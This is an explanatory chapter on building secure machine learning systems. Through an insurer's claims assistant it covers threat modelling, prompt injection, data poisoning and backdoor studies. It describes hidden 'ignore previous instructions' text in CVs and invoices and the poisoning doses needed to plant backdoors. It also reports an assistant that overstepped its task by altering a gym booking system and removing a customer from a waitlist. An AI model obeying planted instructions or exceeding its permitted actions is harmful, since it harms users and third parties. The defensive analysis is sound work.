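# Developing secure and trustworthy machine learning systems

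## What it means for a machine learning system to be secure and to work as intended

Engineers who work on secure and trustworthy machine learning try to build systems that resist attack, cope with failure and do what their owners want. They borrow from computer security, which deals with people trying to break a system, and from safety engineering, which deals with accidents. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers fitted to data, whereas a conventional program follows rules written by hand. An AI system is the model together with the software, data sources, permissions and people around it. Most of the work concerns the system, because a model cannot make a payment or delete a file without the software around it.

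An insurer might use two models. A fraud classifier scores how likely each claim is to be dishonest. A language-model assistant reads and answers claimants' messages, and can pay claims below 5,000 euros without staff approval. The insurer's intended outcome is that honest claimants receive the right sum promptly and fraudsters receive nothing. A good score in training or testing is only a sign of that outcome.

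### Training, language models and agents

The fraud classifier is trained on examples rather than given a written description of fraud. The insurer collects past claims, and its investigators label each one as fraudulent or honest. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are more or less random at first. Given a claim, the formula produces a probability of fraud, and a loss function computes a penalty based on how far that probability is from the label. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. If the claim was fraudulent and the model assigned fraud a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; if it assigned 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The training algorithm averages the loss over a batch of claims, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that average,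 and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with further batches, many thousands of times.

Developers test the model on claims that they held back from training. If they are satisfied, they put it to use, and its weights normally stay fixed from then on. The model scores each new, unlabeled claim, and a human investigator takes over if the score is above some threshold. The test is good evidence of how the model will handle claims that resemble the old ones, but much weaker evidence of how it will handle a kind of claim that did not exist when the insurer collected its data.

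A language model is trained by the same procedure, but to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. The text supplies its own labels, so developers can train on enormous quantities of it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks and defences from the US standards agency NIST, cite an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion weights. A model that has only learned to continue internet text is not yet usable for handling claims. In the typical pipeline they describe, the developer next trains it on a smaller set of exemplary answers. The developer then asks people to compare answers, trains a second model to predict their preferences, and uses the second model's scores as a reward in further training. The insurer does little or none of this. It rents or downloads a finished model and writes a system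 prompt, a description of the job that its software puts at the start of every conversation.

The assistant is also an agent, meaning an AI system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. The surrounding program gives the model the claimant's message and a list of tools. The model writes a request, perhaps to look up a policy or to pay 420 euros. The program executes the request and adds the result to the text, and the model predicts what comes next. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Paying out up to 5,000 euros arguably meets neither condition.

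### Why ordinary software security is necessary but not enough

AI systems run on servers, are protected by passwords, and use libraries that need updating, so the six agencies want organisations to handle AI security within their existing security programmes rather than as a separate discipline. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) drew on 854 repositories of machine learning code and found that the most frequent vulnerabilities were familiar ones: denial of service (overloading a service until it stops responding), missing checks on input, and buffer overflow (writing past the end of a program's allotted memory). Databases of known flaws mostly record coding errors, so this count doesn't measure how common attacks on the models themselves are. It does suggest that an attacker who knows no machine learning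 may be able to compromise an insurer that patches its software carelessly.

A well-patched machine learning system can still have other weaknesses, and the most basic is its training data. A reviewer can find a malicious line in a conventional program by reading it, but reading the insurer's training code would not reveal whether an investigator had taken bribes to approve every claim from a friend's garage, because the code would be the same either way. The NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published jointly by British and American agencies in 2023, states that "training data defines system behaviour".

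Testers also lack a full definition of a right answer. A programmer who writes a sorting function can state exactly what counts as correct, namely the same items in order. If the insurer could state a rule that gave the right verdict on every possible claim, it would program the rule and skip the training. Without such a rule, testers can only check a sample of verdicts. As Vassilev and colleagues point out, the widely used learning algorithms also lack security proofs comparable to those that support much of modern cryptography, and developers adopt many defences because they appear to work, which leaves those defences exposed to newly discovered attacks.

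Language models pose a further security problem because they receive instructions and data as one stretch of text. Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection. An attacker typed a database command into a web form, the website pasted it into a query, and the database ran it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's data so that the database never executes the data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that no such separation is available inside a language model. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model processes all of this text as one sequence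 of tokens and predicts the next one. Developers can make the attack harder by marking the untrusted text or training the model to prioritise the system prompt, but neither measure creates a boundary that the software enforces. David C concludes that prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection largely has, and that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

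Machine learning systems are also harder to repair than conventional software. Adding a single line that checks a length may fix a buffer overflow, but a model's wrong answer has no comparable fix because it results from the combined effect of millions or billions of weights, and a change that corrects one answer can disturb others. Removing the influence of a few bad training records exactly requires retraining from the beginning or from a saved checkpoint. Approximate methods need less computation but offer weaker guarantees.

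### Three ways to miss the intended outcome

Suppose the insurer finds that its assistant has paid a 4,800-euro damage claim on an undamaged car. The insurer's next step should depend a good deal on the cause, which the payment record may not show.

A system may fail to work as intended because an attacker has interfered. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company gives an agent broad access to its machines so the agent can install updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the logs.

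A system may also cause harm by mistake, without anyone intending it or giving a bad instruction. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, describes a hypothetical agent that runs a power grid. The agent has no information that one transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and causes a blackout.

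The remaining possibility is that the system achieved the wrong objective. In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI assistant, which a user had asked to book gym classes, altered the gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that these actions achieved the task in a way the user had not explicitly approved, and that the assistant could not undo the removal. The assistant did well by a proxy objective, which is a measurable stand-in for the intended outcome, in this case something like the number of classes booked.

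Remedies for accidents often fail against attackers. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, explain why with the example of a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets the receiver notice random corruption. But a forger can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, an error rate that is tolerable for accidents may not be tolerable under attack. If the assistant wrongly pays one message in 10,000 and receives 50,000 messages a year, it makes about five bad payments by accident, totalling less than 25,000 euros, which the insurer might well accept. But a fraudster who discovers the wording that set off one of them can send it again every day. If the system's objective is wrong, even a perfect test score does not show that it works as intended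 when the test measures the same wrong thing.

The causes can also contribute to each other. If the classifier consistently underestimates the risk of fraud in claims below 300 euros, the error is accidental, but someone who notices it can exploit it by splitting large false claims into small ones.

Researchers do not agree on what to call these problems. Lin and colleagues would use "security" for protection against deliberate attack and "safety" for the avoidance of unintended harm, which puts both the blackout and the gym booking under safety. They note that others, including the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, also count malicious use as a safety problem. Shah and colleagues group risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent, and they reserve "misalignment" for harm that a system knowingly causes against its developer's intent. Although they define knowing very broadly, an insurer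 investigating a bad payment will seldom be able to establish what its model knew. The insurer can usually tell whether someone tampered with the system, whether the system made a mistake, or whether it did exactly what its score rewarded. Shah and colleagues also separate out harms that arise among many organisations and systems, which no change to a single system would have prevented.

### The main attacks

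Some attacks happen before the model is in use. Data poisoning means putting harmful examples into training data to change what a model learns. A fraud ring might file hundreds of small invented claims that pass as honest, so that the next version of the classifier learns to classify similar claims as honest. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input, perhaps an odd phrase in the description of an accident. The model scores every other claim normally, so ordinary tests will probably miss the backdoor. To use poisoning to plant and exploit a backdoor, an attacker has to get examples into the training data and later supply an input that contains the trigger.

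Other attacks can be carried out on a model that is already trained. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. Researchers have used such inputs to make image classifiers misclassify stop signs as speed limit signs. In prompt injection, the trick in the CV, an attacker plants text in material that a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Training-data leakage occurs when someone uses a model's answers to recover records from its training data, such as a past claimant's medical details, or to confirm that a particular person's record was included. In model theft, an attacker copies the weights or asks the model enough questions to build a close imitation from the answers.

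### The 2023 guidelines and the life cycle

The joint guidelines published by the NCSC and CISA, the US cyber security agency, set three aims for providers of AI systems. The systems should function as intended, be available when needed, and work without revealing sensitive data to unauthorised parties. CISA says that 23 American and foreign cyber security organisations signed the guidelines, and stresses that the guidelines apply to every type of AI system, not only the most advanced models. The aims closely resemble integrity, availability and confidentiality, the three traditional aims of computer security. "Function as intended" is broader than the usual meaning of integrity, since a system can fail to do so even if nobody has tampered with it. The guidelines cover the security side of that aim but not tests of safety and fairness.

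The agencies divide the work into four stages of a system's life. During design, the insurer's staff ask whether the task needs AI at all, what could go wrong, and which actions the assistant should be able to take. During development, they check suppliers and keep records, including where each dataset, model and prompt came from. Before deployment, they secure the servers, prepare for incidents and release the system only after evaluating it, which includes red-teaming, where people or programs try to make it fail. In operation, they log inputs and monitor outputs for sudden or gradual change. They also treat a major update as a new version. The NCSC and its partners warn that changes to data, models or prompts can all change the system's behaviour, so even an edit to the assistant's system prompt may require new tests.

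The guidelines mention disposal only briefly, in a paragraph on technical debt (engineering shortcuts that create more work later). ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, makes it a fifth phase, in which the operator of a retired system securely deletes its data and configuration details. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve earlier frameworks and studies and found that only two cover decommissioning. Disposal matters because a discarded fraud classifier on a forgotten server may still reveal details of the claims it was trained on.

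One model divides the life of a language-model system into 32 stages, from finding data to decommissioning. A new stage begins wherever different people gain access, different assets are exposed or the means of access change. Training on example answers and training on human preferences are separate stages, for instance, because different people could corrupt each. The scheme is based on existing literature rather than a count of attacks, so the exact number of stages is a matter of judgement. A comparison with three major governance frameworks found that their requirements for documentation, logging and reporting cluster around deployment, while the most consequential choices, about data and what the model should be able to do, come much earlier. When an insurer signs a contract for an assistant, for example, another company has already made most of those choices.

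## Writing down the intended outcome and the threats to it

An insurer that buys a finished language model still decides, at the design stage, what job to give it, which records it can reach and how much it can spend. Its staff should write these decisions down before anyone builds the system, so that testers can later check the system against them.

The threat model is the part of this document that sets out what the insurer must protect, from whom, and what the attacker can know and do. In *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 practitioners at seven large organisations. They describe threat modeling with four questions from a practitioners' manifesto: what the team is building, how it might fail, how the team will respond, and whether the analysis was thorough enough.

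### Purpose and losses

The insurer might state its purpose as paying honest claimants what their policies provide within five working days, and paying nothing on dishonest claims. A target such as "automate 60% of claims" would not capture this purpose, because the assistant could meet it by paying every claim. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, puts "defined purpose and permitted use" first in its framework for bank examiners, ahead of risk classification. That order makes sense for an insurer too, since it can't judge the risk of a use before specifying it.

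The assistant's permitted use is fairly narrow. It may answer questions, read the claimant's own policy, and pay a claim below 5,000 euros if the fraud classifier gives it a low score. It also affects people other than the claimants who write to it. Garages and other drivers wait for payment, a claim can contain the medical details of a passenger who has never dealt with the insurer, and all policyholders pay for mistakes through their premiums.

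Next, the staff list the losses that must not happen: someone receives money they are not owed, an honest claimant gets too little money or gets it late, personal details reach someone with no right to see them, or the insurer cannot process claims at all. The list leaves out hackers, software bugs and bad training data because those are causes, and it is easy to forget one.

### From losses to requirements

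System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a form of hazard analysis that Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT, starts from a list like this and works backwards. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if other conditions are bad enough. One hazard for the insurer is that its payment program is about to send money on a claim that does not qualify. The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what. Staff set the assistant's instructions and limits, the assistant sends requests to the payment program, the program moves the money, and confirmations and complaints come back. For each command in the diagram, the analyst considers four ways it could cause harm. For the command "pay", these might be:

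- The assistant does not pay when it should, and an honest claimant goes without.
- The assistant pays when it should not, for example for an undamaged car.
- The assistant pays at the wrong moment, before the classifier has returned a score.
- The assistant stops paying too soon or carries on too long, as when a weekly hire-car allowance continues after the garage has returned the car.

The analyst looks for causes only after this. The assistant might pay for an undamaged car because a fraudster hid an instruction in an invoice. It might also have looked up the wrong claim, or its developers might have rewarded it for closing cases quickly. The analysis therefore covers an attack, an accident and a wrong objective, whereas a list of attackers would have included only the fraudster. However, STPA does not supply a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, so an analyst who has never heard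 of data poisoning probably won't think of it.

Each hazard leads to at least one requirement, which must be testable. A tester can check the requirement "The payment program rejects any request without a low fraud score" in an afternoon by sending requests that break the rule, but "The assistant must resist manipulation" is not testable as written.

Requirements on the models themselves take far more work to check, because testers can only sample a model's behaviour. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of messages. It will pass n randomly chosen test messages with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p equals 3/n. So if the testers see no failures in n messages, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To support a limit of one wrong payment per 10,000 messages, they would need about 30,000 test messages without a failure. Even then, the result would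 hold only for messages like those in the sample, and a fraudster's messages will be different. This is a good reason to place requirements on ordinary software wherever possible.

### Data flows and trust boundaries

A data flow diagram consists of outside parties, processes, data stores, and the flows of data between them. The insurer's outside parties are the claimants, the garages, and the company that supplies the language model. A claimant's message and attachments go to the assistant, which looks up the policy database and sends a request to the payment program. The program gets a score from the classifier and pays. The closed claim goes into an archive, which the insurer later uses to train the next version of the classifier.

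Real diagrams quickly become large. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, studied a smaller company's system that reads customers' e-mails and produces market reports. Their diagram had 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 data flows.

The staff then mark the trust boundaries, the places where data passes from a source the insurer cannot vouch for into something that acts on it. The obvious one is between the claimants and the assistant. Another is between the assistant and the payment program, which should treat the assistant's requests as though a stranger might have written them, because a stranger's text can steer the assistant. A third is between the archive and the classifier's training, because strangers also wrote the archived claims.

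### Listing the attacks

STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, gives analysts six kinds of threat to consider for each element of the diagram: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining powers that one should not have). For instance, someone might write to the assistant in a claimant's name, or a claimant might later deny having asked for a payment. Elevation of privilege fairly describes a claimant's text taking over the assistant's power to pay, but a team that knows only conventional software might think only of stolen passwords under that heading and miss this threat.

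Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues found a gap of this kind. They applied three methods designed for AI systems to the e-mail system and compared the results with a list of ten common risks from OWASP, a software security organisation. The method based on STRIDE listings did not identify prompt injection, even though the system reads e-mails from outsiders. The other two identified it in all four steps they examined. None of the three identified "excessive agency" (giving a model more power than it should have), which is arguably the insurer's biggest problem. The test covered only one system, which wrote reports and did not move money, so the methods might do better on a system where the danger is more obvious.

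The classification by Vassilev and colleagues is a more specific aid. They classify an attack by what the attacker wants, when the attack takes place, what the attacker can do and what the attacker knows:

- The goal may be to make the system unavailable, to make it produce results that suit the attacker (an integrity violation), or to extract private information. For generative models they add misuse, which means getting round restrictions on harmful uses.
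- The stage is either training or deployment.
- The capabilities include control over some of the training data, the model's weights, its source code or the inputs it receives in use. An attacker may also be able only to send queries and see the answers. Whether the attacker can choose the labels on training examples matters too.
- The attacker's knowledge ranges from everything about the system (white-box) to little or nothing (black-box), with grey-box attacks in between.

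A fraud ring that files invented claims to mislead the next classifier is making an integrity attack at the training stage. The ring controls some training data, but investigators assign the labels, and the ring knows little about the model. Writing this down helps the insurer see which of the ring's capabilities it can take away. The insurer can keep outsiders away from the model's weights and source code, but claimants will still control the content of their own claims, and each decision to pay or investigate gives them a hint about how the classifier works. The insurer should therefore expect some dishonest claims to get past the classifier, however well it is trained.

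Vassilev and colleagues also give each type of attack an identifier, so that the insurer and its suppliers can be sure they mean the same one. Indirect prompt injection, where the instruction arrives in material such as an invoice, is NISTAML.015. It is listed under availability, integrity and privacy, since a hidden instruction could stop the assistant from working, trigger a payment or expose a claimant's record. The classification excludes failures without an attacker, such as inaccuracy, so an insurer that relied on it alone would overlook a payment sent twice by accident.

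The March 2025 edition has less than a page on agent security. In November 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft that focuses on attacks on agents and indexes them separately. In the draft, Vassilev and colleagues still classify attacks by goal, capability, knowledge and stage. The new index suits the insurer's assistant better than the old one, but the draft is open for comment until 18 December 2026 and the index's details may change before the final version.

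The draft also uses "super intelligence (SI)" where the earlier edition used "AI". The change follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 directing US federal agencies to replace the term. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The agencies use the term for much more ordinary systems, such as those that detect fraud or serve customers in the OCC's framework.

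MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base run by the American non-profit MITRE, helps analysts see how an attack develops over several steps. It groups techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each step, such as gathering information, gaining access or causing damage. For example, a fraudster might find out which language model the insurer rents, rent the same one and practise until a hidden instruction works. The insurer would see only the final step, when the fraudster submits the invoice.

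### Ranking the threats and deciding what to build

For accidents, the insurer can estimate the annual cost by multiplying how often something happens by what it costs each time. If a time-out causes 20 double payments a year, averaging 600 euros each, the annual cost is 12,000 euros, some of which the insurer will recover. For attacks, a more useful figure is how much the insurer could lose before anyone notices, because a fraudster can repeat an attack at will. If the assistant could pay any account without further checks, and a fraudster obtained 20 payments a day for a week, each of nearly 5,000 euros, the loss would approach 700,000 euros.

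The ranking also depends on what access attackers have, which researchers have often overestimated. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. About 72% said that outsiders had no access to their training data, and under 7% said that it was public. Yet in 13 of 16 poisoning papers from an earlier review, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data. If the insurer trains on 200,000 claims, a ring would have to file at least 20,000 false ones to reach that range, while a ring that files 400 controls only 0.2%. Some attacks do work with small fractions, so the insurer can't dismiss poisoning, but it can reasonably rank it below the hidden instruction in an invoice, which needs only one document.

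The threat also depends on how many queries an attacker can make. Grosse and colleagues found that the attacks in eight of 11 papers on black-box evasion needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. A fraudster would have to file a claim for each query to the insurer's classifier, which is slow and conspicuous. The assistant is more exposed, since a fraudster can practise on a rented copy of the same language model.

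The insurer can now decide what to build. It could have staff approve every payment. If the assistant handles 40 payments a day and each check takes three minutes, the checks take two hours a day. That is not much, and a cautious insurer might well choose this option, given the advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners to use agents only for low-risk tasks. The checks would work only if staff read each claim before approving the payment.

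Suppose the insurer keeps automatic payments, but the payment program makes at most one per policy in 90 days, and only to an account that has been on file for at least 30 days. A ring with ten policies could then take no more than 50,000 euros in 90 days, and would need another policy for each further payment. An honest claimant with a second claim in that period would also have to wait for a member of staff. The insurer also decides not to let the assistant refuse claims, change bank details or set up repeated payments such as hire-car allowances. A named manager accepts the remaining risk. Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend a tolerable level of risk, because it depends heavily on the use.

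| Threat or failure | Requirement | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice and the assistant requests a payment | At most one automatic payment per policy in 90 days, to an account on file for at least 30 days | Checks in the payment program, which the model cannot alter |
| After a time-out, the assistant requests the same payment twice | The same limit | The program records each payment before sending it |
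| A claimant asks about someone else's claim | Searches return only the logged-in claimant's records | Database permissions tied to the login |
| A fraud ring files false claims to influence the next classifier | No group of linked claims enters the training data unchecked | A search for shared accounts, addresses and garages before retraining |
| The classifier misses a new kind of fraud | Investigators estimate the amount of missed fraud every month | Investigation of 200 paid claims chosen at random |
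| The classifier wrongly gives an honest claim a high score | A member of staff decides within five working days | A staff queue with deadlines |
| The assistant closes cases quickly but pays the wrong sum | At least 99% of sampled payments match what the policy provides | Staff recalculate a random sample each month |

The 200 claims have to be chosen at random. If investigators looked only at claims with high scores, they would never find the fraud that the classifier had missed. The table also shows that one limit in the payment program can deal with both an attack and an accident.

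### Whether teams do this

Threat modelling seems to be fairly common among organisations that take software security seriously. The security blog Shostack + Friends describes a community survey, with contributions from more than 60 organisations, in which 88% of respondents said they used STRIDE. Security Compass' *The State of Security by Design and Threat Modeling in 2025* (2025) reports that fewer than half of organisations carry out formal threat modelling on every release, although 68% do it while gathering requirements. These figures may be too high, because Security Compass sells security products and people who answer surveys about threat modelling are probably more interested in it than most.

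There is less evidence about AI systems. The World Economic Forum found that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them in 2026, up from 37% a year earlier. Some 40% reviewed their tools periodically, 24% assessed them once, and about a third had no process. The survey had 804 respondents in 92 countries, according to AB magazine's *companies strengthen cyber defences*. An assessment might only be a questionnaire for the supplier, so the share of organisations that write a threat model for their AI systems is presumably lower than 64%.

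Part of the difficulty may be that the people who build models and the people who worry about attacks have different training. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals. Those with a security background tended to be more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a machine learning background had no statistically significant association with concern. Twelve people are too few to settle this, and the result for work experience in machine learning narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The paper also cites interviews with 28 organisations, where most machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure such systems.

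Knowing about AI security may not be enough either. Among the 271 practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues, those who knew more about it worked on systems that did not differ noticeably in the access outsiders had. Someone needs to be responsible for acting on the threat model. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecMLOps*, propose eight roles for a secure machine learning project and expect the solution architect, who designs the overall system, to have deep expertise in threat modelling. The insurer would be wise to include a fraud investigator too, who knows what dishonest claimants have tried before.

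### Stale lists and paperwork

A host on the ITSPmagazine podcast complained that many organisations do threat modelling once and then forget it, and that it needs specialists and rarely scales. Machine learning arguably makes doing it only once a bigger problem, because a supplier can update a model without the insurer changing any code.

The quality of the documents is also hard to judge. *Auspex* (2025) describes an AI assistant for threat modelling that was tried on eight real banking systems at JPMorgan Chase. Experts had already written threat models for these systems, but their practices varied too much for those models to serve as a standard for comparison. If experts at the same bank work so differently, a completed threat model is weak evidence that anyone has found the important threats.

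These are good objections to a list of attacks that someone files away, but they are weaker against the losses and requirements, which change more slowly. A fraudster may reword a hidden instruction every week, but the rule about which accounts can receive money does not depend on the wording. Giving the assistant a new tool, such as one that books hire cars, does change the data flow diagram, so the insurer should revisit the analysis whenever it changes a tool, model, prompt or source of data. The insurer can also turn many of the requirements into automatic tests that block a release if they fail.

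Making the exercise less laborious would help too. When Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues asked seven members of the company's development team about the three methods, the team rated the only one with its own software tool highest. Team members wanted templates, short training sessions and a link to the system they already used to track tasks. Because they had read a report on the results and had not applied the methods themselves, their answers can't show whether they would keep up the practice. But one of them called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", which suggests even a single exercise can be worthwhile.

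NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. The insurer would still need its threat model to decide what to monitor. For example, because its assistant can pay claims below 5,000 euros, staff should watch for a sudden rise in claims just under that amount, or for several policies that share a bank account.

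## Keeping tampering out of training data and third-party components

The insurer ranked data poisoning below a hidden instruction in an invoice, partly because a fraud ring that files 400 false claims would control only 0.2% of the classifier's training data. Whether 0.2% is enough to poison the classifier depends on what the ring wants it to learn. The insurer trains the classifier itself, but other organisations supply the assistant's language model and most of the software around it, so the insurer has to decide how far to trust data and files it did not produce.

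### How poisoned examples change a model

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower the average loss over a batch, and a poisoned example counts towards that average like any other. If a claim for a staged accident is labelled "honest", training adjusts the weights so that similar claims get a slightly lower fraud score. Correctly labelled claims of the same kind have the opposite effect, and the result depends mostly on how many claims are labelled each way.

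Some attackers only want to make a model worse. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning, and note that developers can usually detect it by monitoring ordinary measures such as accuracy. The damage depends on how much of the data is poisoned. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on text with different fractions of corrupted tokens and measured their perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text was approximately Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned fraction and the constants C and a varied with model size and training length. Under a law like this, the damage shrinks towards zero as ε does, so a few hundred bad documents among billions would do almost no damage.

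Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on a chosen group of inputs. The number of examples the attacker needs is proportional to the size of that group, which may be a tiny part of the dataset. Suppose the insurer has 600 genuine claims for one kind of water damage. The ring's 400 false claims would make up 40% of the examples of that kind, but overall accuracy would hardly change.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker goes further and creates the group by choosing a trigger. Almost no genuine claim contains the trigger, so almost nothing in the clean data counteracts the backdoor's effect on the weights. This is probably why adding more clean data does so little to weaken a backdoor.

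### How many documents a backdoor needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a language model's training data to poison it. Researchers had assumed so, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The intended backdoor would make the model write gibberish after seeing the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

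The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a smaller dataset) to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

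Writing gibberish is an easy behaviour to learn, and it would be of little use to a fraudster. The study did not test harder behaviours, such as an agent taking a harmful action. It also did not show that such a backdoor survives the later training on example answers and human preferences that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

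Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then turned them into agents using only clean data. They designed the backdoor to make the agent run a program of the attacker's choice. When the trigger was an ordinary string that could appear in a user's own request, the largest agent ran the program at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle size and 13.1% for the smallest. A rare string, which the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, worked on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest agent. On standard tests of general ability after the first stage of training, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

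These attacks needed far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried a dose 200 times smaller, or 2,500 documents, so the full dose must have been around 500,000. At the smaller dose, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The backdoor survived clean training, but it is too early to say that a few hundred documents could make a commercial agent misuse its tools.

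An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often text posted in public comment sections would reach it. The researchers inserted comments into stored copies of web pages instead of posting them online. About 3.4% of pages had comment sections, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that dataset builders use. Together, these rates imply that an attempt on a given page would succeed about 0.13% of the time. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. The true number may be higher, since many comment sections have moderators. Text in online advertisements did not reach the training data because it was missing from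 the plain text that crawlers extract.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival. After clean instruction training, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept under 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with stronger backdoors in larger models. The results may differ because opinions about well-known companies appear throughout the clean data and a trigger doesn't, but neither study tested that explanation.

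### Recording where data came from

The insurer can't inspect the text used to train its assistant's language model, but it can keep good records of its own classifier's training data. For each claim, it should record the source, arrival date, labeller and every later change. If it discovers that an investigator took bribes between March and June, it can find the labels that person assigned and have someone else redo them. Without these records, it would have to recheck every claim or keep using labels it no longer trusts. The dates also let the insurer return to a version of the data from before the tampering started.

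The records also need protection. Batzolis and colleagues point out that an attacker who can edit them can disguise poisoned data, and that very detailed records can reveal how an organisation's systems fit together. People who supply or label claims should therefore not be able to change the history of those claims.

A cryptographic hash is a short number computed from a file's contents. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash, so it helps show whether a file has changed. This is useful for datasets that consist of a list of web addresses, because an attacker can buy an address whose registration has lapsed and put up new content. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that dataset publishers provide hashes, so that anyone who downloads the pages can reject those that no longer match. The check also rejects pages with harmless changes, such as a corrected spelling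 mistake, and it misses poisoned content that was already there when the publisher computed the hash.

### Filtering suspicious examples

Filters are meant to remove poisoned examples before training. One early method, Reject On Negative Impact, tests whether adding an example lowers the model's accuracy and excludes it if so. This works reasonably well for examples that damage the model generally, but less well for backdoors, which leave ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. Other filters flag outliers or clusters of similar examples, and work better when the attacker controls a large share of the data.

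Poisoned examples need not look unusual. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) examined poisoned data that an attacker might offer to developers who want higher scores on standard tests. On three datasets, a filter that flags improbable text caught at most 2.8% of the poisoned examples when allowed to flag up to 5% of the clean ones. A second filter, which flags examples that a model still gets badly wrong after some training, ranked nearly all the poisoned examples as less suspicious than the clean ones. A filter that flags examples for looking too ordinary might have done better, but an attacker who expected it could make the poisoned examples slightly more unusual.

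Stricter filtering removes more clean data. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for data that combines media such as images and text. In one test where a quarter of the examples were poisoned, the filter found every poisoned example but also removed a third of the clean ones. It could also miss small sets of poisoned examples, which is a serious weakness if a small set is enough for an attack to succeed. If an attacker plants 5,000 documents, a filter that catches 95% of them still leaves 250 in the training data.

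The insurer could instead limit how much any one source contributes. For example, it might use no more than 20 claims from any group that shares a garage, address or bank account. Only 20 of the ring's 400 claims would then reach the training data, if the insurer recognised the links between them. A large honest garage would also lose most of its claims from the training data, so the insurer might raise the limit for garages it has inspected.

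### Splitting the data and taking a vote

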